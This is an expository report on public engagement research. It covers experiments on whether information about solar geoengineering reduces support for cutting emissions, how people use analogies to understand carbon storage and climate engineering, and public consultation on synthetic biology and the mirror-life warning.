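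That adjustment is open to question. The other answers, which people gave after reading the texts, included whether they felt morally obliged to help with climate change. If the text on solar geoengineering affected their sense of obligation, adjusting for it could distort the comparison. The analysis also covered only 658 of the 1,262 people who finished the experiment, because the researchers removed those who finished too quickly or answered "don't know" to important questions.

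The evidence that purchases did not fall is stronger than the evidence that they rose. Judging by the margins of error on the unadjusted averages, a true fall of more than about 0.15 offsets is unlikely. Even people who thought the technology would work, and so had the most reason to cut back on offsets, did not buy significantly fewer.

Greater alarm about climate change doesn't seem to be the main reason for any rise in offset purchases. Of those who read about solar geoengineering, 42% said it had made them more alarmed and 3% less alarmed. But people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets in the adjusted analysis. Merk and colleagues think these people were trying to make the technology unnecessary.

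In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among people who had first read about solar geoengineering and 65.5% among those who had not. As before, the unadjusted difference could be due to chance, but it became statistically significant, at 3.5 percentage points, after an adjustment that used answers people gave after the reading. The comparison group was given nothing else to read, so any real effect might have come from thinking about climate change for longer.

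The average hid differences between people with different values, as in the nanotechnology experiment by Kahan and colleagues. Support for the tax rose from 80% to 86% among egalitarians and stayed at 46% among people who favoured hierarchy, so the text widened the gap between them from 34 points to 40. No group became less supportive, so a campaigner for the tax might still be pleased.

### Larger experiments

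Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tried to avoid several of these weaknesses. Their 2,284 American participants each read three short texts. Two, on abortion and gene editing, were included to keep participants from guessing the researchers' purpose. The third was about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence, which they could keep or donate, and could click on links to real petitions.

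| | Racism text | Emissions-cutting text | Solar geoengineering text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to a climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

The researchers mainly compared the first and last columns and found no significant differences. Unlike most researchers, they also calculated how large an effect they could rule out. For donations, this was a change of five percentage points in either direction. Only about 15% of people donated, so a five-point drop would mean losing a third of the donors. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a collapse in support than against a modest decline.

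The result in the last row of the table depends on the comparison group. People who read about solar geoengineering were about as willing to cut their own emissions as people who read about racism, but less willing than those who read about cutting emissions. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1 time in 200. But this is one of many possible comparisons, and actual donations showed no similar gap. If the gap is real, the most likely reason is that the emissions text encouraged people slightly and the geoengineering text did not. Someone with room for only one message might then lose that slight encouragement by choosing solar geoengineering, even though hearing about it does not make people less willing to cut emissions.

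Telling people about both solar geoengineering and cutting emissions seems safe. In April 2024, researchers randomly assigned 2,509 Americans to read about solar geoengineering, cutting emissions, both or neither. They asked about political views and climate concern before anyone read the texts, which avoids the problem with the two earlier adjustments. None of the texts significantly changed average support for eight climate policies. Reading about solar geoengineering made people less confident that technology could solve climate change without large emissions cuts, the opposite of what would be expected if it had made them complacent.

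In the largest test, described in *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement*, Merk and Wagner showed Facebook posts from an American environmental charity to about 340,000 people. Some posts described geoengineering as part of a sensible mix of policies, while others called it a "techno-fix" or Big Oil's latest excuse, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024). The researchers counted likes and newsletter sign-ups and compared them with responses to ordinary posts about cutting emissions. They found little or no effect in either direction, except with some extreme messages. Clicking "like" is free, so the results tell us less about people's willingness to make sacrifices than the German offsets do, but people behaved as they normally would online.

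### When support does fall

Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that some descriptions of solar geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions among both conservative and other Americans. In an interview for Resources for the Future's *Nature vs. Unnature*, Kaitlin Raimi said that support fell when people read that solar geoengineering would be a major solution to climate change, but did not change significantly when they read that it might deal with part of the problem.

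The people in that experiment responded sensibly to what they had read, since a technology that really would solve most of the problem would reduce the need for other measures. If they made a mistake, it was believing an exaggerated description, which most of them had no other knowledge to check against. An accurate account of the technology's limits would address this better than saying nothing about the technology.

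Raimi has reviewed many papers and says that most find no effect or very small effects in either direction. But nearly all of these experiments asked people about a technology that sounds frightening and might not work. Reactions could change if research made it look safer. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, tested this with a game in which group members each decided how much to contribute to cutting emissions. The prospect of solar geoengineering generally increased cooperation, but contributions fell significantly as the technology became more effective and its results more certain. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to contribute less, while those it might harm contributed more.

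*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* reports an earlier game that gave no support to the moral hazard worry. The 2026 game suggests that such reassuring results may not last, because a successful research programme could create the moral hazard that experiments with an untried technology fail to find.

### Why voters cannot answer for governments

Merk and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover policymakers or interest groups. A government could weaken its climate targets even if voters were as concerned as before, because ministers wanted to postpone the cost or an industry had lobbied them. Voters who still want emissions cuts can punish a government that abandons those cuts, but many will never hear about a change in a carbon price or a research budget.

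*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) uses an economic model to describe one way solar geoengineering could weaken efforts to cut emissions, even if everyone understands the technology. If solar geoengineering is certain to continue once it starts, it initially lowers the carbon tax. That helps fossil fuels and reduces the reward for developing green energy or ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. But if there is a risk that the cooling will suddenly stop, the social cost of emitting carbon can be even higher than it would be without solar geoengineering. Real governments may not set carbon taxes as the model assumes, so the effect may not occur in practice.

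Policymakers may also misjudge the public. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate game by Andrews, Delton and Kline in which players acting as citizens did not reduce their efforts to cut emissions, though players acting as policymakers partly expected them to.

Raimi told Resources for the Future that proposals to ban solar geoengineering in individual US states had surged over the previous year, with most or all coming from Republicans and many linked to theories that the government causes hurricanes. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) reports an experiment with 2,000 American voters in which the source's political party affected support for the technology more than how the message described it did.

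### The cost of not testing the fear

In 2009, *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* listed the fear of undermining emissions cuts among four reasons why scientists had done so little research on climate engineering. It called the relationship "too complex and multi-faceted to currently assign clear directionality". That described the evidence fairly, but part of the question was easy to test. In 2015, about 15 years after Keith had named the worry, Merk and colleagues ran what they believed was the first experiment on whether information about solar geoengineering changed what people did. They used an online panel and gave each participant €10.

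Communicators who fear that a message will weaken support for cutting emissions can test it before deciding to withhold it. They should say in advance how large a fall in support would worry them, and recruit enough people to detect it. They should also test the exaggerated versions that enthusiasts are likely to spread, since Raimi and colleagues found the clearest harm from those. One comparison group should read about the same problem with no mention of the new technology, and another should read nothing relevant, because the two comparisons can produce different results.

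Withholding information about solar geoengineering also means that some people first hear of it from a chemtrails video. Surveys had already found belief in secret spraying in 2010, and it is unclear whether earlier information would have prevented it. But staying silent did not keep the subject out of public discussion.

Experiments on individuals can't test whether ministers or oil companies will use solar geoengineering as an excuse not to cut emissions. Keeping the public uninformed wouldn't protect against that, because voters who have never heard of the technology can't object.

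## How do people use comparisons to understand an unfamiliar technology?

People usually compare an unfamiliar technology with something they already know, and assume that some of what is true of the familiar thing is also true of the new one. The Americans in the first carbon storage interviews did this when they brought up household rubbish and nuclear waste. A comparison can lead someone to a false belief about how a technology works, but it can also express a reasonable doubt that an expert diagram leaves out. To tell which, researchers have to find out what the person concludes from it.

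### How an analogy works

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) describes three stages of reasoning by analogy. People first remember a known case. They then match its parts with parts of the new case, and if the known case has a feature connected to the matched parts, they infer that the new case has it too. Finally, they may check whether this conclusion contradicts anything else they know about the new case.

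A good analogy depends on a shared pattern of relations, such as what causes what, and the things compared need not look alike. For example, people often reason about electric current as if it were water flowing through pipes. But people tend to think of cases that look similar. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to make a persuasive analogy for a situation that matched the plot of a well-known film, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying pattern matched.

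Surface likeness is a useful guide because things that look alike often work alike. People make mistakes when they carry over a conclusion from one thing to another that looks similar but works differently.

### Buried carbon dioxide and buried nuclear waste

Suppose someone learns that engineers plan to pump carbon dioxide deep underground, and she thinks of nuclear waste. Both come from power stations, nobody wants either, and both go into rock for good. Reiner and Nuttall (2011), in *Public Acceptance of Geological Disposal of Carbon Dioxide and Radioactive Waste*, go through the similarities and differences, including these:

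| | Radioactive waste | Carbon dioxide | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term plan | Leave it deep in rock | Leave it deep in rock | Yes |
| What holds it in | Several barriers | The rock formation alone | No |
| Yearly amount from one large plant | 30 tonnes of spent fuel and 800 tonnes of less radioactive waste | About 6 million tonnes | No |
| Harm from a small exposure | Regulators assume that no dose is completely safe | None at low concentrations | No |
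| Number of sites in a country | Few, often one | Many | No |
| Who promises that it is safe | Energy companies and government | Energy companies and government | Yes |

Someone who compares storing carbon dioxide underground to burying radioactive waste may wrongly conclude that even a small leak would poison the people living above it. Small exposures to radioactive waste are harmful, or at least regulators assume so, but small exposures to carbon dioxide are not. Most of the gas from a slow leak would mix with the air and add to global warming, as it would have if nobody had captured it. However, it can suffocate people if it collects in a basement or a hollow.

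Her other conclusions may still hold. She might infer that the gas could escape, and the differences in the table offer little reassurance about that, since there is far more of it and no container around it. She might also infer that she should not simply trust the promise of safety. The two cases do match on this point, since Reiner and Nuttall list governments and the energy industry among the least trusted actors in both.

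Some opponents of CCS compare it instead to the 1986 disaster at Lake Nyos in Cameroon, where a sudden release of carbon dioxide killed about 1,700 people. The gas had built up in the lake's bottom water, which did not mix with the water above, until something, probably a landslide, disturbed the layers. Reiner and Nuttall object that nothing in CCS works like this. The disaster does show that a large cloud of carbon dioxide can kill, but it is not evidence that gas stored in rock would come out all at once.

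### How words bring other risks to mind

Two people can reach opposite conclusions about the same risk because they compare it with different things. Visschers, Meertens and colleagues (2007), in *How Does the General Public Evaluate Risk Information?*, held 11 individual interviews and seven group discussions in Maastricht, the Netherlands. Participants read newspaper articles that the researchers had written about little-known risks, such as acrylamide, a substance in some foods that may cause cancer.

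Participants made more than twice as many comparisons unprompted as they did in answer to a question about them. One woman thought of chips and crisps, which she already considered unhealthy because of the fat, and concluded that acrylamide was bad for her too. She overlooked that bread can also contain it. Another thought of insecticide on fruit, decided that nobody could avoid such things, and accepted the risk.

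Visschers and colleagues surveyed members of a Dutch internet panel with four weekly questionnaires and analysed the answers of 256 people. In the first week, people rated the dangers of food irradiation, bird flu and trains carrying chlorine, and named another risk that each brought to mind. A week later, they rated the risks they had named. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.40 to 0.48.

The researchers also asked about unrelated risks, such as flooding, to check whether people were rating everything as dangerous. For bird flu and chlorine, the correlation with the unrelated risk was significantly weaker, but for food irradiation it was not. People rated each unfamiliar risk before they named the comparison, so the survey can't show that the comparison influenced the rating.

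In this study, people mostly chose comparisons based on the words in the technology's name. "Food irradiation" reminded them either of other food risks, such as genetically modified food, or of other kinds of radiation, such as mobile phones. The risks they named were not consistently closer to food irradiation in how dangerous or controllable people thought they were. This fits Gentner's point about surface likeness and means that a technology's name can affect what people compare it with.

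Reiner and Nuttall point out that supporters of carbon capture and storage (CCS) carefully avoid calling the burial of carbon dioxide "disposal", although nobody intends to retrieve the gas. Nuclear specialists would call it disposal, because they use that word for sealing waste in rock permanently. They use "storage" for a temporary arrangement, often above ground, with people watching over it.

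A listener who knows the nuclear terms might infer from "carbon storage" that someone will always monitor the gas and could bring it back up. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling participants in the briefing that the gas is supposed to stay underground permanently, whichever word they use. They could also use one word with half the participants and the other word with the rest, and see whether the comparisons change.

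### Toads, trains and blood pressure pills

When people discuss a technology at length, they also come up with comparisons that have little to do with its name. For *Making sense of climate engineering* (2017), Wibeck, Hansson and colleagues held 23 group discussions with 136 people in Japan, New Zealand, the United States and Sweden. Climate engineering includes solar geoengineering and removing carbon dioxide from the air. The organisers did not mention the topic when recruiting, so participants could not read up on it. The moderators started with open questions and introduced information gradually.

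Participants often called the idea scary or compared it to science fiction. In several countries they brought up animals that people had introduced on purpose and then could not control, such as toads in Australia and possums in New Zealand. A man in Japan thought of the railways around Tokyo, where an accident north of the city can stop a train far to the south. He said that if Japan cooled down, a heatwave might hit the United States.

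A railway looks almost nothing like the climate, but the two are alike in an important way. Both are connected systems, where a disturbance in one place can have effects far away. The toad comparison is weaker, because reflective particles do not breed and the cooling after a volcanic eruption is temporary. But participants mainly used the toads to argue that well-meant interventions in nature can have unforeseen effects, and scientists raise the same concern about climate engineering.

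Medical comparisons were also common. One New Zealander called climate engineering "a blood pressure pill but no change of lifestyles". This describes solar geoengineering fairly accurately, because reflecting sunlight would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. It is a less convincing reason to reject the technology, because doctors also prescribe blood pressure pills to people who should exercise more, and many of those patients are right to take them.

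Most participants were critical, but quite a few in the Japanese groups were enthusiastic about new technology and mentioned mobile phones and LED light bulbs. This may reflect a national difference, but it may also reflect recruitment, since the invitations in the other three countries mentioned global environmental issues and the Japanese ones did not. Nearly everyone in the study took climate change seriously, including all the Americans, so a group with more sceptics might have thought of other comparisons.

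### When communicators choose the comparison

Researchers can supply the comparison themselves, sometimes without noticing. In a 2010 British public discussion of geoengineering, the facilitators repeatedly called machines that capture carbon dioxide "artificial trees", and told participants that putting sulphur particles into the stratosphere was no different to a volcano. Support for the machines rose during the discussions, and participants preferred the technologies they thought of as natural. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Like artificial trees?*, suspected that the facilitators' wording had contributed.

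In an online experiment, 412 people read a factsheet of just over 200 words that ended with a quotation from an invented scientist. In one version, the scientist said that one technology "acts like an artificial tree" and that another imitates a volcano. In the other version, he described "a chemical process and large industrial machinery" and said his team would inject particles into the upper atmosphere.

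People who read about trees and volcanoes were slightly more supportive of geoengineering, a statistically significant difference. But Corner and Pidgeon found no significant overall effect when they analysed the question about support together with two others about risks and benefits. Which text people read explained only about 1% of the variation in support.

The experiment also can't show which description influenced people. Corner and Pidgeon call the second version a standard description but concede that "injection" has medical overtones. The phrase "large industrial machinery" may have put people off as much as the comparison to a tree attracted them. A third group that read neither description would have helped to separate the two effects.

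People who considered geoengineering natural were much more likely to support it, and adding three questions about nature raised the share of variation in support that was explained from 8% to 43%. However, one of the three asked whether humans should be manipulating nature in this way, which is close to asking whether they should use geoengineering at all. Corner and Pidgeon think comparisons with nature would have a substantially larger effect in everyday conversation, where people hear them often. They may be right, but people also hear competing comparisons in conversation. The University of Nottingham's blog contrasts "planetary sunscreen", which suggests protection, with "dimming the sun", which sounds sinister.

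Comparing the technology to a volcano helps explain the physics, since scientists got the idea from the cooling that follows eruptions, but it is poor grounds for suggesting that the technology is safe or natural. An eruption is a single event that nobody chooses, whereas people would have to release the particles deliberately and keep releasing them. Corner and Pidgeon advise communicators to be cautious with natural analogies if they don't want to sound too positive. Visschers and colleagues recommend testing comparisons on the audience first and explaining how the familiar risk differs from the new one.

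### Using a comparison to win an argument

Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg (2018), in *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies*, argues that researchers pay too much attention to analogies as a way of understanding and too little to their use in persuasion. A 2000 report for the American government's nanotechnology programme, written to attract funding, said the technology could matter at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers put together. A few years later, scientists compared carbon nanotubes with asbestos fibres in a successful call for more research on toxicity.

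People can also use the same case to argue for opposite conclusions. Policymakers saw the public rejection of genetically modified food as a failure, while laypeople in discussion groups tended to see it as a success because ordinary citizens had stopped something that powerful companies wanted. At a public debate in Vienna in 2012, a student brought up thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, to argue that nobody had tested nanotechnology properly. A politician called thalidomide a great example because regulators had learned so much from it, though he admitted he couldn't rule out something similar happening.

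People can use the same comparison to make different points, which creates a problem for researchers coding interviews. In one Austrian discussion of nanotechnology in food, participants compared it with genetically modified food five times and made a different point each time, including that only producers would benefit and that labelling rules have flaws. A coder who recorded only "genetically modified food" would have counted one belief five times.

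Schwarz-Plaschg also criticises the mental-models approach for treating inconsistent analogies as a problem. Her objection is reasonable when the analogies concern different aspects of a technology. For example, a person can consistently compare nanotechnology with asbestos when talking about long-term harm and with medicines when talking about regulation. But it is inconsistent to think both that stored carbon dioxide is as harmless as the bubbles in lemonade and that any leak would be deadly.

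She is less persuasive when she plays down tests of whether an analogy is valid. She argues that these tests don't explain which analogies people accept, and she thinks acceptance depends more on who makes the comparison and whether the audience knows the earlier case. She may well be right, but a comparison can convince a whole country and still be wrong. A communicator who wants to avoid spreading errors has to check whether the two cases match in the ways the comparison implies.

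### Is the comparison a misconception?

A comparison can misdescribe how a technology works but still be accurate about the people in charge of it. Cox, Pidgeon and Spence (2021), in *But They Told Us It Was Safe!*, found this kind of comparison in British workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the air. The researchers had not mentioned fracking, which releases gas by cracking underground rock with high-pressure fluid. According to UKERC's *Fracking may have impacted public trust in new technologies*, participants often brought it up anyway, although they lived in Cardiff and Norfolk, hundreds of miles from any drilling or protests.

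One of the three technologies discussed was enhanced weathering, which involves spreading crushed rock so that it absorbs carbon dioxide. When participants compared it to fracking, many were drawing a conclusion about officials and experts, who had assured them that fracking was safe and were now giving similar assurances about enhanced weathering. A coder who checked their remarks against an expert diagram of the process would mark the comparison as an error, because the two technologies have little in common physically.

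To assess that conclusion, someone would have to find out whether the earlier assurances were false and whether the same organisations, incentives and checks are involved this time. A geologist can't refute it by explaining how the rock absorbs the gas. The argument is strongest when the organisation is the same, as in Nevada, where the department in charge of the planned repository also ran the leaking weapons plants, and weaker when "they" means a ministry in one case and a university laboratory in the other. Cox and colleagues advise against playing down risks to avoid such reactions, according to Drill or Drop's *Fracking fears hit public trust in climate technologies* (2021).

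Asking about a comparison can change opinions as well as reveal them. In *Perception spillover from fracking onto public perceptions of novel energy technologies*, Westlake, John and Cox used a national survey and two focus groups to study deep geothermal energy, which draws heat from far underground, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Fracking could make people more negative about geothermal energy, but some people prompted to think about fracking became more positive about hydrogen because it seemed so different. Interviewers should therefore let people offer their own comparisons before suggesting any.

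### What to record

For each comparison, the researcher should write down the known case, the conclusion the person draws from it, and whether she keeps that conclusion when someone questions it. It also helps to note who brought up the comparison first. These invented entries show why the name of the known case is not enough:

| Known case | Conclusion | After questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste | A small leak of carbon dioxide would poison the neighbours | Drops it on learning that small amounts are harmless |
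| Nuclear waste | Nobody can promise to look after the site for centuries | Keeps it and asks who would pay |
| Fracking | Official assurances about carbon removal are worth little | Keeps it but would trust an independent inspector |

The first entry is a misconception that a leaflet can correct. The second raises a real issue, since Reiner and Nuttall describe active debate over how long monitoring should last and who should be responsible for it. The third suggests that the person wants a different inspector more than a better explanation.

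The interviewer has to wait until the open part of the interview is over before questioning a comparison. She can first ask how the technology is like the thing it was compared to and how it differs, which tests the comparison without supplying any facts. Then she can mention one relevant difference and ask whether it matters. Some people will agree out of politeness, so she should ask them to explain their conclusion again in their own words. People who give up the comparison but keep the conclusion probably believed it already and were using the comparison to illustrate it. A leaflet that corrected only the comparison would be unlikely to change their minds.

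## How has the public been consulted about synthetic biology and its potential for catastrophe?

Researchers have often asked the public about synthetic biology, but seldom about catastrophe. When people discussed the design of new organisms, some mentioned biological weapons and accidental releases, but participants talked more about scientists' motives, who would profit and whether regulators could keep up. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned that "mirror life", a kind of organism that doesn't yet exist, could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants around the world. The discussion since then seems to have been mostly among specialists.

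Synthetic biology is a standard example of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve good or harmful ends. Understanding how a microbe causes disease can help someone develop a vaccine or hurt people. Anyone who consults the public about the field therefore has to decide how much to tell them about misuse.

### Three workshops in Britain

TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* reports the results of the most thorough consultation, which took place in 2009 and 2010. Two British research councils that fund the science started it. TNS-BMRB, a research agency, recruited 160 people in London, Newcastle, Edinburgh and North Wales for a series of three workshops, and 129 of them came to the last one.

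Participants first discussed science in general. They brought up weapons without prompting, but their example was "surgical strikes" in modern warfare. At the end of the evening they heard a very brief introduction to synthetic biology, which they found both exciting and scary. Misuse was already a major concern, though they felt just as strongly that the research should not stop. It is hard to tell how much the introduction prompted this concern.

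They then talked to friends, looked at websites and came back with questions for scientists, which TNS-BMRB condensed into five:

- What is the purpose?
- Why do you want to do it?
- What are you going to gain from it?
- What else is it going to do?
- How do you know you are right?

These questions are mostly about motives and unforeseen effects. Participants didn't think scientists meant harm, but worried that excitement and the pressure to publish would make them overlook risks. International regulation was perhaps the biggest concern. People also feared that large companies would patent the results and create monopolies.

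Bioterrorism came up mainly in discussions of regulation. Participants thought terrorists probably had easier methods, but that the danger could become real as the field advanced. They also expected armies to look into it. When they discussed medical uses, some worried that people would deliberately create viruses, but more worried that scientists would keep redesigning organisms until nobody could predict how they would behave. The report's summary lists misuse among the public's fears, but its table pairing hopes with concerns leaves it out.

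The research councils had expected controversy over bioterrorism and "playing god", according to a blog post from the UK government (2014). Participants felt uneasy about treating nature, especially complex or sentient creatures, as a set of parts, but TNS-BMRB considered this a lesser issue. Most could accept the creation of life if the benefits were large enough and scientists went about it with humility.

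### Which experts did the participants hear from?

Specialists disagree about how likely it is that someone will use synthetic biology to cause a catastrophe. Those who worry most argue that as the tools get cheaper and reach more people, more people will be able to do serious harm. Sceptics reply that cheap tools don't come with the practical skill to use them. The absence of such a catastrophe so far doesn't settle the argument, because sceptics can take it as a sign that the task is hard, while worried specialists can answer that the tools are too new for it to be strong evidence.

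The participants probably heard little of this dispute. To prepare the workshops, TNS-BMRB interviewed 41 people, including nine scientists and engineers, seven social scientists and ethicists, and five from government or regulators. The groups did not include one for security specialists. The interviewees generally thought that amateur "garage biology" was over-hyped, but that its growth could raise the risk of accidents or even bioterrorism. One regulator asked how anybody could respond in proportion to "a completely unknown risk".

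TNS-BMRB used these interviews to write composite viewpoints for the participants to discuss, representing a scientist, social scientists, a campaign group and industry. A biosecurity specialist might have given the participants stronger reasons to worry about an attack, or better reasons not to. Much like the experts, the participants came to see misuse as unlikely now but possible later. This agreement is weak evidence that either group was right, because the organisers had chosen which experts to consult.

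### What the American polls added

Hart Research Associates polled Americans about synthetic biology from 2008 onwards for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. In the first poll, 9% of 1,003 adults said they had heard a lot or some about the subject (Peter D. Hart Research Associates, 2008). Five years later, 23% of 804 adults said so (Hart Research Associates, *Awareness & Impressions Of Synthetic Biology*, 2013).

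The 2013 interviewers asked people what they thought synthetic biology was. About a third said something unnatural or man-made, 15% mentioned recreating life or manipulating genes, and 10% thought of artificial limbs. The listed answers, the least common of which was given by 5%, do not include weapons. But when asked which risk concerned them most, 28% chose harmful things such as biological weapons, 27% the morality of creating artificial life, 20% human health and 12% the environment.

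The first question was about what the field is, so it gave people little reason to mention weapons. But the interviewers also read out a text saying that organisms in "the wrong hands" could become weapons, a connection many people had probably never made before. An earlier poll is another reason for caution. The Wilson Center reported that in 2009, weapons and the morality of creating life were also the top concerns about synthetic *biofuels*. Those who put weapons first may simply have picked the most frightening item on the list.

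The text itself had a large effect:

| View of synthetic biology, 2013 | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits will outweigh risks | 18% | 24% |
| About equal | 40% | 38% |
| Risks will outweigh benefits | 15% | 33% |
| Not sure | 27% | 5% |

The share who saw more risk than benefit rose from 16% to 43% among Evangelicals, but only from 13% to 20% among people with no religion, so the gap between the two groups grew from three points to 23. Kahan's team similarly found that balanced information on nanotechnology divided people by their values. Hart's text also raised moral questions about how to define life, which may have mattered more to Evangelicals than the weapons did. The poll had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from asking people again.

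Most Americans nevertheless wanted the research to continue. In 2013, 61% said it should move forward and 34% preferred a ban until scientists understood the risks better. The split was about the same in 2010, when Hart polled 1,000 adults, according to R&D World's *The public looks at synthetic biology — cautiously* (2010).

The Wilson Center's *Focus Groups Tackle Synthetic Biology* describes two discussion groups held in April 2014. Participants had more room to choose their own worries, and they concentrated on unforeseen and unintended consequences. Two groups can't represent a country, but these concerns resemble what the British participants said and differ from the poll's top concern.

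### Later studies

More recent researchers have mostly asked about useful applications. Rook, Zwart and Dogterom (2025), in *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications*, gave 8,382 people in 13 countries short descriptions of possible uses of synthetic cells, such as treating cancer, making biofuel and recycling industrial waste. Starkbaum, Braun and Dabrock (2015), in *The synthetic biology puzzle*, held focus groups in Austria and Germany, where participants wanted the technology introduced gradually and cared about who would benefit. The UK government's *Engineering biology public trust survey findings* (2024) reports a survey of 3,000 adults about five applications. According to the University of Cambridge, only about one in ten felt able to explain even part of the field.

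Nobody seems to have published a mental-models study of synthetic biology. *Scientists' and the Public's Views of Synthetic Biology* comes fairly close, because it combines a survey of researchers in the field with one of American adults. The two groups differed substantially in religion and ideology, so some of their disagreements may have been about values.

Mental-models studies have examined products related to synthetic biology. *Exploring the general public's and experts' risk and benefit perceptions*, a paper on cultured meat in Singapore, describes one by Hagemann and Scholderer on rice bred with radiation or chemicals. The experts concentrated on risks that regulators could assess under existing law, while consumers also worried about environmental risks that the law did not cover. An expert baseline for synthetic biology with the same limits would probably leave out a catastrophe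 that no regulator had yet considered.

### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because these systems largely depend on recognising the shapes of molecules. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The group could not rule out that the bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. It thought scientists were at least a decade away from being able to make them.

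Adamala and colleagues argue for restraint without relying on a particular probability of disaster. They warn that the harm from mirror organisms could be irreversible and that containment might fail through evolution or human error. If someone made a version weakened for safety, somebody else could remove the safeguards. Drugs and resistant crops could protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them everywhere. They consider the benefits fairly small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. They conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the danger isn't extraordinary.

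A similar argument could block a lot of research if a plausible catastrophe were enough by itself to justify a ban. The argument is more limited here because the proposed ban is narrow and would have few downsides. The group wanted no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules or on most research into synthetic cells.

Some of the 38 authors had wanted to create mirror bacteria themselves. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind. This might have reassured the participants in the British workshops, who had feared that scientists would be too excited about their own projects to see the risks. One participant, a man over 55, had also anticipated the point about containment. He doubted that engineered bacteria would die outside the laboratory, because bacteria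 evolve and already live in places where people thought nothing could.

### How other scientists replied

Cara (2026) put the title question of *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* to several experts. One answered "Not at all", because nobody had come close to making mirror life. That is a weak reply to people who had said it was at least ten years away. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, also stressed that mirror life is a long way off, but added that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable, competitive or stable outside tightly controlled conditions.

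Robinson's doubt matters more, because the predicted disaster requires the bacteria to thrive in the wild. Adamala and colleagues accept that their analysis is uncertain, and the most direct way to test it would be to build the organism. Researchers can study how immune systems react to separate mirror molecules, as the group recommends, but that won't show how a whole bacterium would fare in a forest.

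It is also hard to judge how widely scientists share the concern. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with that verdict, but Glass signed the warning. Another signatory, Matthew Nicotra, is an author of all three papers on the subject published in 2026 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. One of them, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues' *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), suggests that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in ten to 30 years. These sources are not independent confirmation of the warning, though that does not make it wrong.

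### Who has discussed it since?

The group had called for a conversation that included the public, and several scientific meetings followed in 2025. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* (University of Kent Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Washington that October, with audience polling, open debate and a session on public engagement. The audience consisted of scientists, biosafety officers, policy analysts, ethicists and congressional staff. They discussed how governance and public dialogue might develop alongside the science, but not whether anyone should ever do the work, which was the main question in the warning.

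Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that, by July 2026, few non-specialists had heard of mirror life and governments had no strategy for explaining it. They propose that governments make their messages accessible, transparent and suited to each audience, choose analogies carefully, and prepare for objections and misperceptions. Preparing for misperceptions requires knowing what people believe, but no study of lay beliefs about mirror life seems to have appeared yet.

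The advice on analogies is sensible because the name already suggests one. Cara's article opens with the mirror universes of science fiction. Adamala and colleagues compare the bacteria to an invasive species with few natural predators. That comparison fits better than the one to imported toads did in the climate engineering discussions, because bacteria breed.

### How much should a warning disclose?

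Describing a danger in full may help the people who would cause it, but the public may suspect a cover-up if the description is too vague. The British participants already feared that scientists would withhold information about worst cases.

The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) announced that the warning came with a technical report of about 300 pages. The scientists said it was not always best to draw attention to a threat, but they gave two reasons for doing so this time. Researchers with good intentions might otherwise have built mirror bacteria without realising the danger. Building them within a decade would also take a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project, so the report would be of little use to a malicious group in the near future. The scientists wanted to discuss controls while mirror bacteria were still that hard to build.

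Their reasoning suggests a rule for other cases, which is to publish when the ignorance of well-meaning people is more dangerous than what malicious people could learn. By the same rule, nobody should publish instructions that an attacker could use this year. The answer can change over time, because a detail that is harmless when the work needs hundreds of specialists may be harmful when it needs five.

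Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, add that secrecy would not work, because the materials and skills exist worldwide, and that it could make rival governments suspect each other of developing a weapon. They recommend openness, especially between the United States and China. Drew Endy, one of the scientists behind the warning, told Stanford University (2024) that he feared adding to public anxiety about biotechnology, but thought it better to bring such fears into the open.

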